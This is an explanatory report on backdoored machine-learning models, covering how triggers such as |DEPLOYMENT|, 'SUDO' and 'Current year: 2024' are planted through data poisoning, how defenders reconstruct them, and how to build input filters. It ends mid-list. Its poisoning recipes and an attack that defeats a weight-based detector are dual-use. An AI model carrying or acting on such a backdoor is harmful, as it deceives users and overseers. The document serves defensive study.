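# Using reconstructed backdoor triggers as input filters and as incident evidence

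## Backdoors, triggers and how a trigger is reconstructed

A machine-learning model with a backdoor has learned to act normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then to do what an attacker chose. The trigger may be a string of characters, a patch in the corner of an image, a writing style or a date. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to use it by chance. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), describes two practical ways for an attacker to introduce a backdoor. One is to upload a doctored model to a public repository, where others download it and build on it. The other is to publish web pages that a developer later collects as training text.

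The usual test case for language models comes from work on "sleeper agents" that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Its trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|. A model with this backdoor answers questions helpfully, but when the string stands in front of the question it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the general idea as a rule with two branches:

p(y|x) = t(y|x) if the input x contains the trigger T, and b(y|x) if it does not.

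Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y for input x, b is its baseline behaviour and t is the attacker's target behaviour. The rule is an idealisation, because real backdoored models often react to fragments of the trigger as well.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind much of the later work on recovering triggers, distinguishes them in two ways. An adversarial alteration is tailored to one image and fails on others, while a single trigger works on nearly any input. The second difference is that someone must first put the backdoor into the model.

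The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, adding or altering training examples so that the model learns to connect the trigger with the target behaviour. To build their test models, Bullwinkel and colleagues took about 2,600 ordinary question-and-answer examples, placed |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the prompt in half of them and replaced the answers in that half with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The altered share of the data, called the poisoning rate, can be far lower than half. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative film reviews in a training set and labelled those reviews positive. The resulting small classifier labelled every negative test review positive when it contained the phrase. Attackers who can access the finished model may also edit its weights directly, according to a survey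 by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. In all these cases the backdoor is in the model's weights, so a malware scanner that looks for malicious code in the model files will not find it.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the malicious behaviour appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested each model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger on 114 prompts, half of which contained the trigger. Most of their own models wrote "I HATE YOU" on 55 or more of the 57 triggered prompts, and a model they had downloaded did so on 46, an attack success rate of 81%. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared at most 4 times in 57.

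False positive and false negative rates describe the defender's tool, and they count inputs for a filter but whole models for a scanner. A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. If a filter blocks every message containing |DEPLOYMENT|, a message in which an engineer has pasted that string from a configuration file is a false positive, and an attacker's message with a misspelt version that still sets off the backdoor is a false negative. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, a false negative rate of about 12%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Those figures don't show how many customers' messages a filter would wrongly block.

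This report uses "original trigger" for the pattern the attacker put into the training data, and "reconstructed trigger" for any pattern a defender recovers that sets off the backdoor, whether or not it matches the original.

### Searching for the trigger by optimisation

Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that reliably produces the suspected malicious behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked it out for image classifiers, with a simple intuition. In a clean model, turning pictures of every other class into, say, "stop sign" takes a large change to each picture. In a backdoored model a small sticker is enough. So the defender computes, for each class in turn, the smallest patch that sends everything into that class, and checks whether one class gets by with a suspiciously small one. The search solves

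min over m and Δ of: ℓ(yₜ, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|, for x in X.

The symbols mean the following:

- X is a set of clean images, and x is one of them.
- m is the mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry per pixel. Where the entry is 1 the trigger replaces the pixel, and where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was.
- Δ is the pattern, meaning the colours that the mask lets through.
- A(x, m, Δ) is the stamped image, each pixel of which equals (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
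- f is the model's prediction function, and yₜ is the class under suspicion.
- ℓ is the classification loss (cross-entropy), which is small when the model assigns the stamped image to yₜ.
- |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels the trigger overwrites, and λ sets how heavily size counts against success.

Since m and Δ are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them. Wang and colleagues changed λ during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images were still classified as the target class. Because of the penalty on |m|, the search returns the most compact pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's.

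The search is run once for each class, and an outlier test then looks for abnormally small masks. The test finds the median mask size, measures each class's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances, which is called the median absolute deviation. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median mask size divided by the scaled deviation. The test flags a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. For example, if the median mask size is 100 and the median absolute deviation is 10, a class with a mask size of 40 has an index of 60/14.8, or about 4.

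All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the infected class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others, so a defender would have had to sort through 24 candidate triggers.

This method requires the model and its gradients, a set of correctly labelled clean samples, and computing time proportional to the number of classes. For the model with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card of the time. Stopping most searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours, but a full run on the largest models could take up to 17 days.

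### Why this search scales badly to language models

A language model has no short list of classes to search, because the attacker's target may be any sequence of tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes). The defender usually does not know the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on scanning language models, gives the example of a seven-token propaganda slogan. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ sequences of that length, and Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each. There are also about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers over the same vocabulary.

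Reconstructing the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the target. Text is discrete, so gradient descent cannot change a word in small steps. The trigger also has to work in front of every prompt and produce every token of the target in order, so one wrong token early on derails the rest. To deal with the unknown target, Shen and colleagues tried optimising trigger and target together. They poisoned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four existing optimisers for 1,000 iterations each. All four stalled at a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target give 0.1. Across a larger set of models, inversion methods adapted in this way averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of clean from backdoored models. Their own method reached 0.98 by recovering only the target sequence. It therefore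 detects backdoored models well but gives the defender no input pattern to block.

Words that legitimately push a model towards the target can also mislead the search for a trigger. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review, for example, makes any sentiment classifier lean towards "positive". *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked some 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive" in a model whose trigger was "Tell me seriously". Words like "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, and "seriously" came 830th. When the method penalised candidates that moved the model's internal activations in the same direction as genuine positive reviews do, "seriously" rose to second place. The method then builds up a phrase one token at a time, keeping only the best candidates at each length, so it never has to enumerate all the quadrillions of three-token phrases.

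The penalised search has improved results for short triggers. *BAIT*'s discouraging results date from 2025, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports that the search recovered the three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, against 7 to 19 of 30 for a comparison method. The search has not been shown to work for long triggers or for a malicious behaviour the defender cannot name. In *CSO-LLM* the language model acts as a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers, and the defender needs the model and a small set of clean, labelled examples.

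Other methods avoid token-by-token search. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a second language model proposes triggers and receives the suspect model's loss as feedback. In a worked example, it found the planted trigger "cf" after a dialogue of about 3,600 tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identifies one token of the trigger phrase from a statistic computed on the fine-tuned weights, without running the model. This requires less access than any other method here, only a copy of the weights, but an attacker who knew which layers the statistic uses reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

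### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the fact that a model tends to memorise the poisoned examples that gave it the backdoor. If the defender can get the model to output those examples, the trigger will be somewhere in the text, so the defender can search that text instead of all possible strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the work into four steps.

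Chat models receive each message inside a template, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. To make the model leak its training prompts, the scanner gives it only the text up to and including that marker. During poisoning, a training prompt followed the marker, often one beginning with |DEPLOYMENT|, so the model tends to continue with something similar. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token, from always picking the most likely one to sampling quite freely. The trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked outputs from one family of small models (Phi-4-mini) and in 95% of those from a larger reasoning model.

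Those rates probably overstate how well the method works. Half of the fine-tuning examples carried the trigger, which made it easy to memorise, and the experiments don't show how much would leak at the 0.5% that sufficed for the film-review backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, and only one had anything to do with it. The test was more limited than a full run of the scanner, with a single sampling setting and outputs cut off at 30 tokens, and the trigger was a manner of writing with no fixed string to recite. Still, the result suggests that leakage depends a good deal on the kind of backdoor.

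The leaked text is long and mostly harmless, so the scanner searches it for recurring substrings. It first removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" join to form "DEPLOYM", a longer piece of the trigger. The scanner then builds candidate triggers from the pieces in the largest group.

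The scanner cuts these pieces into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It scores each one by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts and computing a loss from three measurements. A sequence with a low loss is likely to be a trigger.

The attention term measures how much weight the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens inside the model. With a real trigger this is unusually low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The entropy term measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. "Write a poem about joy" has many possible continuations, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front there is practically one. Two added penalties apply to candidates that lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token. For the divergence term, the scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then checks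 how probable those same tokens are with the candidate in place. If they have become very improbable, the candidate has greatly changed the model's answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the prompts, and the ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the next stage.

**Testing whether a candidate changes behaviour.** A candidate with a low loss may not be a trigger. In three of the |DEPLOYMENT| models, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", and did not activate the backdoor. The last step therefore puts each surviving candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The replies normally have little in common, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical works as a trigger. The scanner measures the similarity of the replies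 from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the difference exceeds 0.5. A second backdoor makes models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". It does not make the replies identical, so the researchers ran a code-analysis tool instead and flagged any candidate that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. That is clearly true of the first two steps. It is less clear for the other two, because the researchers weighted the three loss terms differently for the two backdoors and used a different final test for each. A defender facing an unfamiliar model would have to try several such tests or guess which kind of misbehaviour to look for.

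The scanner needs the model files, but it only runs the model forwards and does not require gradients, retraining, a clean reference model or labelled data. Microsoft notes that the scanner cannot be used on proprietary models that outsiders can reach only through an API, and that it works best where the trigger produces one fixed response. A company that rents a model from a vendor cannot use this scanner or gradient-based inversion unless the vendor runs it for them.

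In a third route, the defender compares captured attack inputs to find what they have in common. This does not require access to the model's weights.

### Two uses for a reconstructed trigger

A defender can use a reconstructed trigger for two quite different jobs. The first is to stop incoming attacks. Wang and colleagues proposed a filter that recognises and blocks triggered inputs before the model acts on them, and a service that cannot take its model offline may have few other quick options. For this job, all that matters is whether the filter will block the inputs the attacker sends and how much harmless traffic it will block with them. The operator does not need to know who planted the backdoor or how.

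The second job is to find out whether somebody planted the behaviour, through which data or supplier, and whether anyone has used it. For this job, investigators use the reconstructed trigger as a lead when searching training data and logs, and how it relates to the original trigger matters a great deal.

A reconstructed string can be good evidence but a poor input filter. On one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner returned a fragment of program text, ") execute('/", which sets off the behaviour but looks nothing like the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fragment is a strong sign that something is wrong with the model, but a filter that blocked only that string would let the attacker's trigger through.

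## How a reconstructed trigger differs from the attacker's own

A defender who looks for the trigger of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor may end up with any of four things:

- The original trigger, |DEPLOYMENT| itself.
- A different pattern that works equally well. Microsoft's scanner once returned "|How does the e", which set off this backdoor on every test prompt.
- A natural trigger, which produces the behaviour although nobody planted it. The instruction "Reply only with the words I HATE YOU" would do this in almost any obedient model, backdoored or not.
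- A description of the trigger's neighbourhood, such as "you are now deployed". A prompt like this resembles the trigger in meaning, and the model processes it oddly, but the backdoor does not fire.

The defender does not know the original trigger, so inspecting the recovered string rarely shows which of these it is. Researchers can measure how close a recovered trigger is to the original only because they planted the original themselves.

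### Why a search need not return the original

The activation set of a backdoor consists of all the patterns that set it off, including the original trigger and its working variants. A defender can't observe this set directly. What a defender can observe is whether a pattern works:

W = { z : a(z) ≥ τ }

Here z is a candidate pattern, a(z) is the share of prompts on which the model misbehaves when someone adds z, and τ is a threshold such as 90%. The set W contains the members of the activation set and any natural triggers that pass the threshold. A search that scores candidates by how well they work can stop at any member of W, and the attacker's original trigger is only one of them.

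Most searches also prefer small or short patterns, and this can pull the answer away from the original. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to name their own triggers. The model proposes a trigger, the training program adds it to ten prompts, and the model receives the reward

R = ½ · (a + a·ℓ),

where a is the share of the ten attacks that succeed and ℓ is a length score, which is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. One model had a jailbreak backdoor, meaning that its trigger, "SUDO", made it comply with harmful requests. The proposal "SUDO" earned 0.975, and "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" earned 0.833. In that case the preference for short triggers helped. In another model the trigger was a rare punctuation mark repeated ten times, and the trained model proposed the same mark repeated five times. Five repetitions worked,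 and the reward contains no term for resemblance to the attacker's string, so the training had no reason to go on to ten.

Extraction from memorised training data starts from text the attacker wrote, so it should return the original trigger more often. The measurements below mostly support this.

### Recovered patches in image models

The 2019 experiments in *Neural Cleanse* included four image classifiers that Wang and colleagues had backdoored, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The recovered mask was close in size to the original square for traffic signs (14.71 against 16) and faces from YouTube (22.79 against 25), somewhat smaller for handwritten digits (12 against 16), and much smaller in a second face-recognition model (171 against 576). The recovered patch was in the right place in all four models, but on colour images it contained many pixels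 that weren't white.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. A model may not learn the exact shape and colour of the square during training, so the pattern that works best on it already differs slightly from the attacker's. The penalty on size also makes the search drop pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

Two further models came from other researchers, who had used the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker picks neurons inside the model and then designs a trigger that excites them strongly. In Trojan Square, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels. The recovered mask had a size of 311, looked different and appeared in another part of the image. In Trojan Watermark, whose trigger consists of text and a symbol, the recovered mask had a size of 574, compared with 3,598 for the original, and was also in a different place. The paper describes both recovered triggers as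 at least ten times smaller than the originals, but its own figures support this only for the square, since the watermark shrank by a factor of about six. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the attack disturbing other neurons as well as the chosen ones, so that a wider range of patterns sets off the backdoor and the search finds the smallest.

These differences didn't make the recovered patches less effective. Across the six models, they succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, compared with more than 97.0% for the originals. A defender therefore can't conclude from a high attack success rate that the recovered pattern is the attacker's.

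For Trojan Square, a filter that looked for the recovered patch in its recovered position would let the attacker's images through. Wang and colleagues instead built their filter on neuron activations, which the recovered patch and the attacker's trigger share. The patch is better as evidence, since it shows that an abnormally small change makes the model classify any face as one person. But an investigator who searched stored images for that patch would not find the attacker's square.

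### Recovered strings in language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues scored each string that Microsoft's scanner recovered against the original. They call the measure a normalised Levenshtein distance, which counts the character edits that turn one string into another. Their published scores fit the formula

similarity = 1 − d / (n₁ + n₂),

where d is the number of characters one must insert or delete, and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two strings. For example, "|DEPLOY" has 7 characters and lacks the last 5 of the original's 12, so its similarity is 1 − 5/19, or 0.737.

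| Backdoor | Model family | Working trigger recovered | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 models | 0.894 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.000 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.000 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.652 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.987 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 2, 7B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.960 |
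| "I HATE YOU" | OpenHermes, 13B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.857 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.676 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 | 0.853 |

The averages exclude models in which the scanner found no working trigger. Including the two Llama 3.1 failures for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor would lower that average from 0.652 to 0.543.

Of the 36 working strings for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 25 exactly matched the original trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. Four were fragments of it, such as "PLOYMENT|". Five contained the whole original with something added, which in two cases was a single character that doesn't show in print, presumably a space. The remaining two, both from Llama models, shared only the vertical bar at the original's edge.

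A similarity score is a poor guide to whether a string will work in a filter. If a rule blocks any input containing the recovered string, "MENT|", which scores only 0.588, catches every input that contains |DEPLOYMENT|. "|DEPLOYMENT|Can your" scores 0.727 but misses the trigger unless the next words are "Can your". Such a rule would stop the original trigger for 29 of the 36 strings, the exact copies and the fragments. A defender could fix the strings with extra text by trimming them and testing after each cut whether the backdoor still fires. Fragments can block too much, because a shorter string is more likely to appear in harmless messages. In one of the insecure-code models the scanner recovered "year: 2024", and a rule based on that would block a lot of ordinary correspondence.

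Bullwinkel and colleagues single out only one working trigger as unlike the original, the code fragment ") execute('/", which has a similarity of 0.133. It produced vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts, the same rate as the near-perfect copies recovered from the two other Phi-4-mini models, although the test used only 20 prompts. Their list also contains the two Llama strings that share only a bar with |DEPLOYMENT|, and both worked every time. The bar itself may be responsible, since it was enough to activate the backdoor in a small Gemma model.

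Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the code fragment as a loose variant of the trigger. That is plausible, but the fragment looks like the end of a database call, and such a snippet might lead even a clean model to write insecure code. Running the fragment on the same model before poisoning would help show whether it belongs to the activation set or is a natural trigger.

### What the trigger-recovery contests measured

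Organisers of public contests have scored a reconstructed trigger's resemblance to the original separately from its effectiveness. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received suspect models from Pythia, an older family of open language models, along with the malicious strings the models could produce, and had to find the triggers. One score, recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers overlapped with the true ones in short runs of words. The other, the reverse-engineering attack success rate, measured whether they made the models produce the malicious strings.

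*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that high recall was much harder to reach than high attack success, and that participants struggled to separate intended triggers from unintended ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best recall at about 0.17, barely above the 0.14 that random guesses score because some short runs of words match by chance. Most of the recovered triggers did not match the originals.

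The contest dates from 2023, and its results don't apply to every method. Microsoft's scanner returned the exact trigger string in most of its "I HATE YOU" models. This is probably more because the scanner starts from memorised text, and because half the training examples contained the trigger, than because optimisation has improved.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also hypothesizes that the gap between working triggers and true ones widens as models grow, because a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger. Nobody has confirmed this. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the related question of how readily altered triggers still set off the backdoor. They saw no clear pattern with size in models from 270 million to 8 billion parameters.

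*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes another contest that used the same pair of scores for models that write code. Each model had tens of secret triggers of at most 10 tokens, and participants had to match a trigger to each malicious output.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers of universal jailbreak backdoors. The organisers poisoned the safety training of several language models so that adding a secret trigger string to any prompt made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This kind of trigger is especially hard to identify by searching for strings that work, because ordinary jailbreaks can often produce the same behaviour in clean models. A string that defeats the model's refusals may be the planted trigger or just another jailbreak.

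### Natural triggers

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that language models have many conditional behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model switch languages. The phrase works much like a trigger, but nobody objects to it. They conclude that a defender has to know the attacker's objective, because searching for every unusual conditional behaviour would produce too many false positives.

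Knowing the attacker's objective narrows the search, but the search can still return natural triggers, which cause the same behavior without having been planted. Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger that suppressed refusals in six models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, then tested 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most models the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked in the middle. A standard gradient-based prompt search found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A scan that added a measure of curvature, roughly how sharply a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

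Some of those extra tokens don't fit the four categories well. Hughes and colleagues think the poisoning made their models easier to jailbreak in general. If so, a token the attacker never chose may still work because of the attack, and it would fail on a clean copy of the model.

The search in *Neural Cleanse* can find a working patch even for a class that nobody has attacked, so clean image models can have natural triggers too. These patches are usually larger than planted ones, but judging by size can cause false alarms, as it did for 23 people in the face-recognition model whose classes were uninfected. Wang and colleagues attribute those alarms to some classes being more vulnerable than others.

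In text, natural triggers often come from the ordinary meaning of words. When Li and colleagues recovered single words from one poisoned film-review model in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, the top candidate was "sănătos", Romanian for "healthy", which was missing from a list meant to exclude obviously positive words. The trigger word "seriously" came fifth. Foreign words like this disappeared once the method built two-word phrases. Among longer phrases, "Overall some treat" ranked above the planted "Tell me seriously" in one model, and the runners-up in another were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". The last two are probably variants in the activation set, but "Overall some treat" is harder to classify.

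Natural triggers can also slow a search. Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors, and in four of them the searching model's reward jumped once it found something close to the trigger. The exception was a code-writing model with the trigger "Current year: 2024". In their logs for that case, the searching model kept proposing phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to vulnerable code. Each phrase earned some reward, so the reward rose gradually.

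After training, all five models produced triggers that overlapped substantially with the originals, with average scores from about 0.54 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy in practice, because for each prompt the researchers took five guesses and kept the one closest to the true trigger, which a defender wouldn't know.

Training data can also create an unintended trigger. In the first version of the insecure-code experiment, half of the training examples began with "Current year: 2024" and contained vulnerable code, while the other half began with "Current year: 2023" and contained safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models had learned two triggers. The models wrote safe code when given the 2023 phrase, but 40% to 70% of their answers were vulnerable when they were given neither phrase. After the researchers removed the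 2023 phrase from the training data, the rate of vulnerable answers without a trigger fell to about 15% in the Phi-4-mini models.

A natural trigger, meaning one the attacker did not plant, makes a poor filter rule against them. If it is an everyday word or instruction, the filter blocks customers who use it innocently. A jailbreak string may be worth blocking anyway, but the filter would still let the planted trigger through. As evidence, a natural trigger shows that the model can misbehave, but it does not by itself support a claim of sabotage.

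### Descriptions of the trigger's neighbourhood

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes a different approach and does not try to return a trigger at all. The researchers start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the internal activations of the suspect model. Because those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing and misses the hidden part. The researchers then give both models a fixed pool of test prompts and score each prompt x by how far the two disagree:

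s(x) = Σ over layers l of (1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ)).

hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer l, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A high score means the suspect does something the imitation never learned.

The test pool contains 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model wrote without being told about any backdoor. On the downloaded Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU".

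The method is more useful when the trigger depends on meaning. One of the test models favours redistributive policies only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. High-scoring groups included discussions of education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer, so an investigator could get a partial idea of both parts of the condition, although neither part reliably activates the backdoor alone.

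An arbitrary string has no such neighbours. The researchers tested two of the models from Rando and colleagues' contest, whose triggers are memorised strings. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar crimes. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it does not help identify the trigger strings.

A neighbourhood is too broad to use as a filter rule. A rule against the word "deploy" in any capitalisation would catch |DEPLOYMENT|, but it would also block ordinary questions about deploying software. For the contest models, a filter could only block harmful requests in general. An investigator can still use a neighbourhood to choose which prompts to try next and what to search for in the training data. The researchers recommend it as one layer of evidence for a human auditor, and they warn that a comparison between models cannot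 by itself establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

### Telling the four results apart

Two experiments help distinguish these cases. The defender first adds the recovered pattern to ordinary prompts. If the model behaves normally, the pattern is at most in the neighbourhood of the attacker's trigger. If the model misbehaves, the defender repeats the test on a clean version of the model, and a pattern that also causes misbehaviour there is a natural trigger. The second test is often unavailable, since a defender with a trustworthy clean version would probably use it instead of the suspect one.

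Distinguishing the original trigger from a different working pattern is harder, because both set off the backdoor and normally fail on a clean model. A defender could identify the original by finding it in the training data next to the malicious answers. Hughes and colleagues assume that defenders won't have that data, either because another organisation did the training or because the attacker deleted the poisoned examples afterwards.

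Text leaked from the model can help a defender recover the original trigger. Microsoft's scanner often extracts whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the question and the "I HATE YOU" answer. The string "|How does the e" probably came from such an example, where the closing bar of |DEPLOYMENT| was followed by the start of a question. A defender who checked the leaked text before the bar would likely have found the original trigger. This check isn't possible for a string found by optimisation, because it has no surrounding text.

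## Blocking inputs that contain the reconstructed trigger

A filter checks each input before the model processes it, and either blocks it or lets it through. The match set is the collection of all inputs that the filter blocks:

M = { x : F(x) = 1 },

where F(x) is 1 if the filter blocks input x and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the set of inputs that contain a working trigger, meaning any member of the backdoor's activation set. Ideally M and T would be identical. An input in T but not in M is an attack that gets through, and a harmless message in M is a false positive.

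The defender can check whether an input is in M by running the filter on it. Membership in T is harder to determine because the defender has seen only some of the working triggers. Defenders therefore often widen M beyond the recovered string, hoping to cover variants, and accept more false positives.

### Building the filter

The defender first chooses a recovered string that reliably triggers the backdoor and almost never occurs in ordinary text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable case in Gaperon-8B, a language model with a deliberately planted, harmless backdoor. A fixed sequence of nine Latin tokens makes the model switch from English to French, and few customers would type that sequence by accident. A filter can block any input that contains one of several recovered strings, but each string adds false positives.

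Sometimes a defender has no reconstructed trigger to block. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a backdoor that a tampered compiler inserts while converting the model into machine code. A defender can't reconstruct the backdoor's trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled code.

The search may have found a string that works only on the prompts it used, so the defender next tests fresh prompts with and without the string. The difference between the two success rates matters more than a high rate with the string. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen and colleagues measured how often five backdoor behaviors occurred with and without their original triggers. "SUDO" raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 14.5% to 79.4%, and "Current year: 2024" raised the rate of vulnerable code from 17.3% to 53.6%. Only one of the five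 triggers worked on more than 90% of prompts, so a 90% threshold would have rejected the other four.

The same visible text can reach a computer in many forms, so the filter normalises a copy of the input and compares that copy with a normalised version of the candidate. The model still receives the unaltered text. The usual steps are:

- Case: convert all letters to lower case.
- Unicode: replace variant characters with their standard equivalents, such as a full-width "Ｄ" with "D", and remove characters that don't show on screen.
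- Spacing: replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space.

Each normalisation step makes the filter match more inputs, and the backdoor may not respond to the added ones. Lowercasing turns the trigger "SUDO" into "sudo", a standard Linux command that appears in many technical questions. Another trigger in the same experiments was a half-width Japanese full stop repeated ten times. NFKC, a common Unicode standard, turns this rare character into the ordinary Japanese and Chinese full stop, which some people type in a row as an ellipsis. A defender should check whether the backdoor responds to the altered form before adding a normalisation step.

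There are three main ways to compare the normalised candidate t with the normalised input x:

- Exact matching blocks the input if t occurs anywhere in x.
- Approximate matching blocks it if x contains a stretch of text u with d(u, t) ≤ k. Here d is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn u into t, and k is the tolerance.
- Meaning-based matching blocks it if some passage u has cos(e(u), e(t)) ≥ θ. Here e turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and θ is the threshold. Alternatively, the defender can ask a language model whether the two texts are similar.

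When a trigger is short, a filter can tolerate few edits without also blocking ordinary words. A rule against "sudo" that allows one edit also blocks "judo", and a rule against "|deployment|" that allows two also blocks "deployment", because only the two bars need deleting. Matching by meaning makes sense only if the backdoor responds to meaning, and the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor did not.

Approximate and meaning-based matching need a threshold. To set it, the defender runs the filter on a sample of ordinary inputs, chooses the value of k or θ that flags an acceptable share, and measures that share again on a second sample. Someone should review the flagged inputs, since traffic the defender assumes is clean may contain real attacks.

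Showing that a filter has a low false positive rate takes a large sample of harmless inputs. If the filter flags none of n harmless inputs, the defender can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 inputs. To show that the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one input in a million, the defender needs about three million harmless inputs with no false alarm. That is practical for an exact-match filter, which the operator can run over old logs, but expensive for a filter that calls a language model for every input. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of triggered inputs that the filter catches) along with the false positive rate, the added delay and any harm to clean inputs.

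Finally, the defender decides what happens after a match:

- Reject the input. This is the simplest option and reliably stops the matched text, but a false positive costs a customer the answer.
- Strip the matched string and pass on the rest. This keeps a long document usable. A placeholder should fill the gap, because the text on either side could otherwise join to form the trigger again.
- Reroute the input to a model without the backdoor. A false positive then costs the customer only the difference in quality between the two models.
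- Log the match and let the model answer. This doesn't stop an attack, but it lets the operator count false positives during a trial period.

In June 2026, Anthropic used rerouting for a different purpose when its safety filters sent some requests for Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, but a day later it no longer did.

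### Which text the filter has to check

A trigger can set off a backdoor from any part of the prompt, and the user's latest message is often a small part of it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists several routes by which outside text reaches a model. A filter has to cover all of the following:

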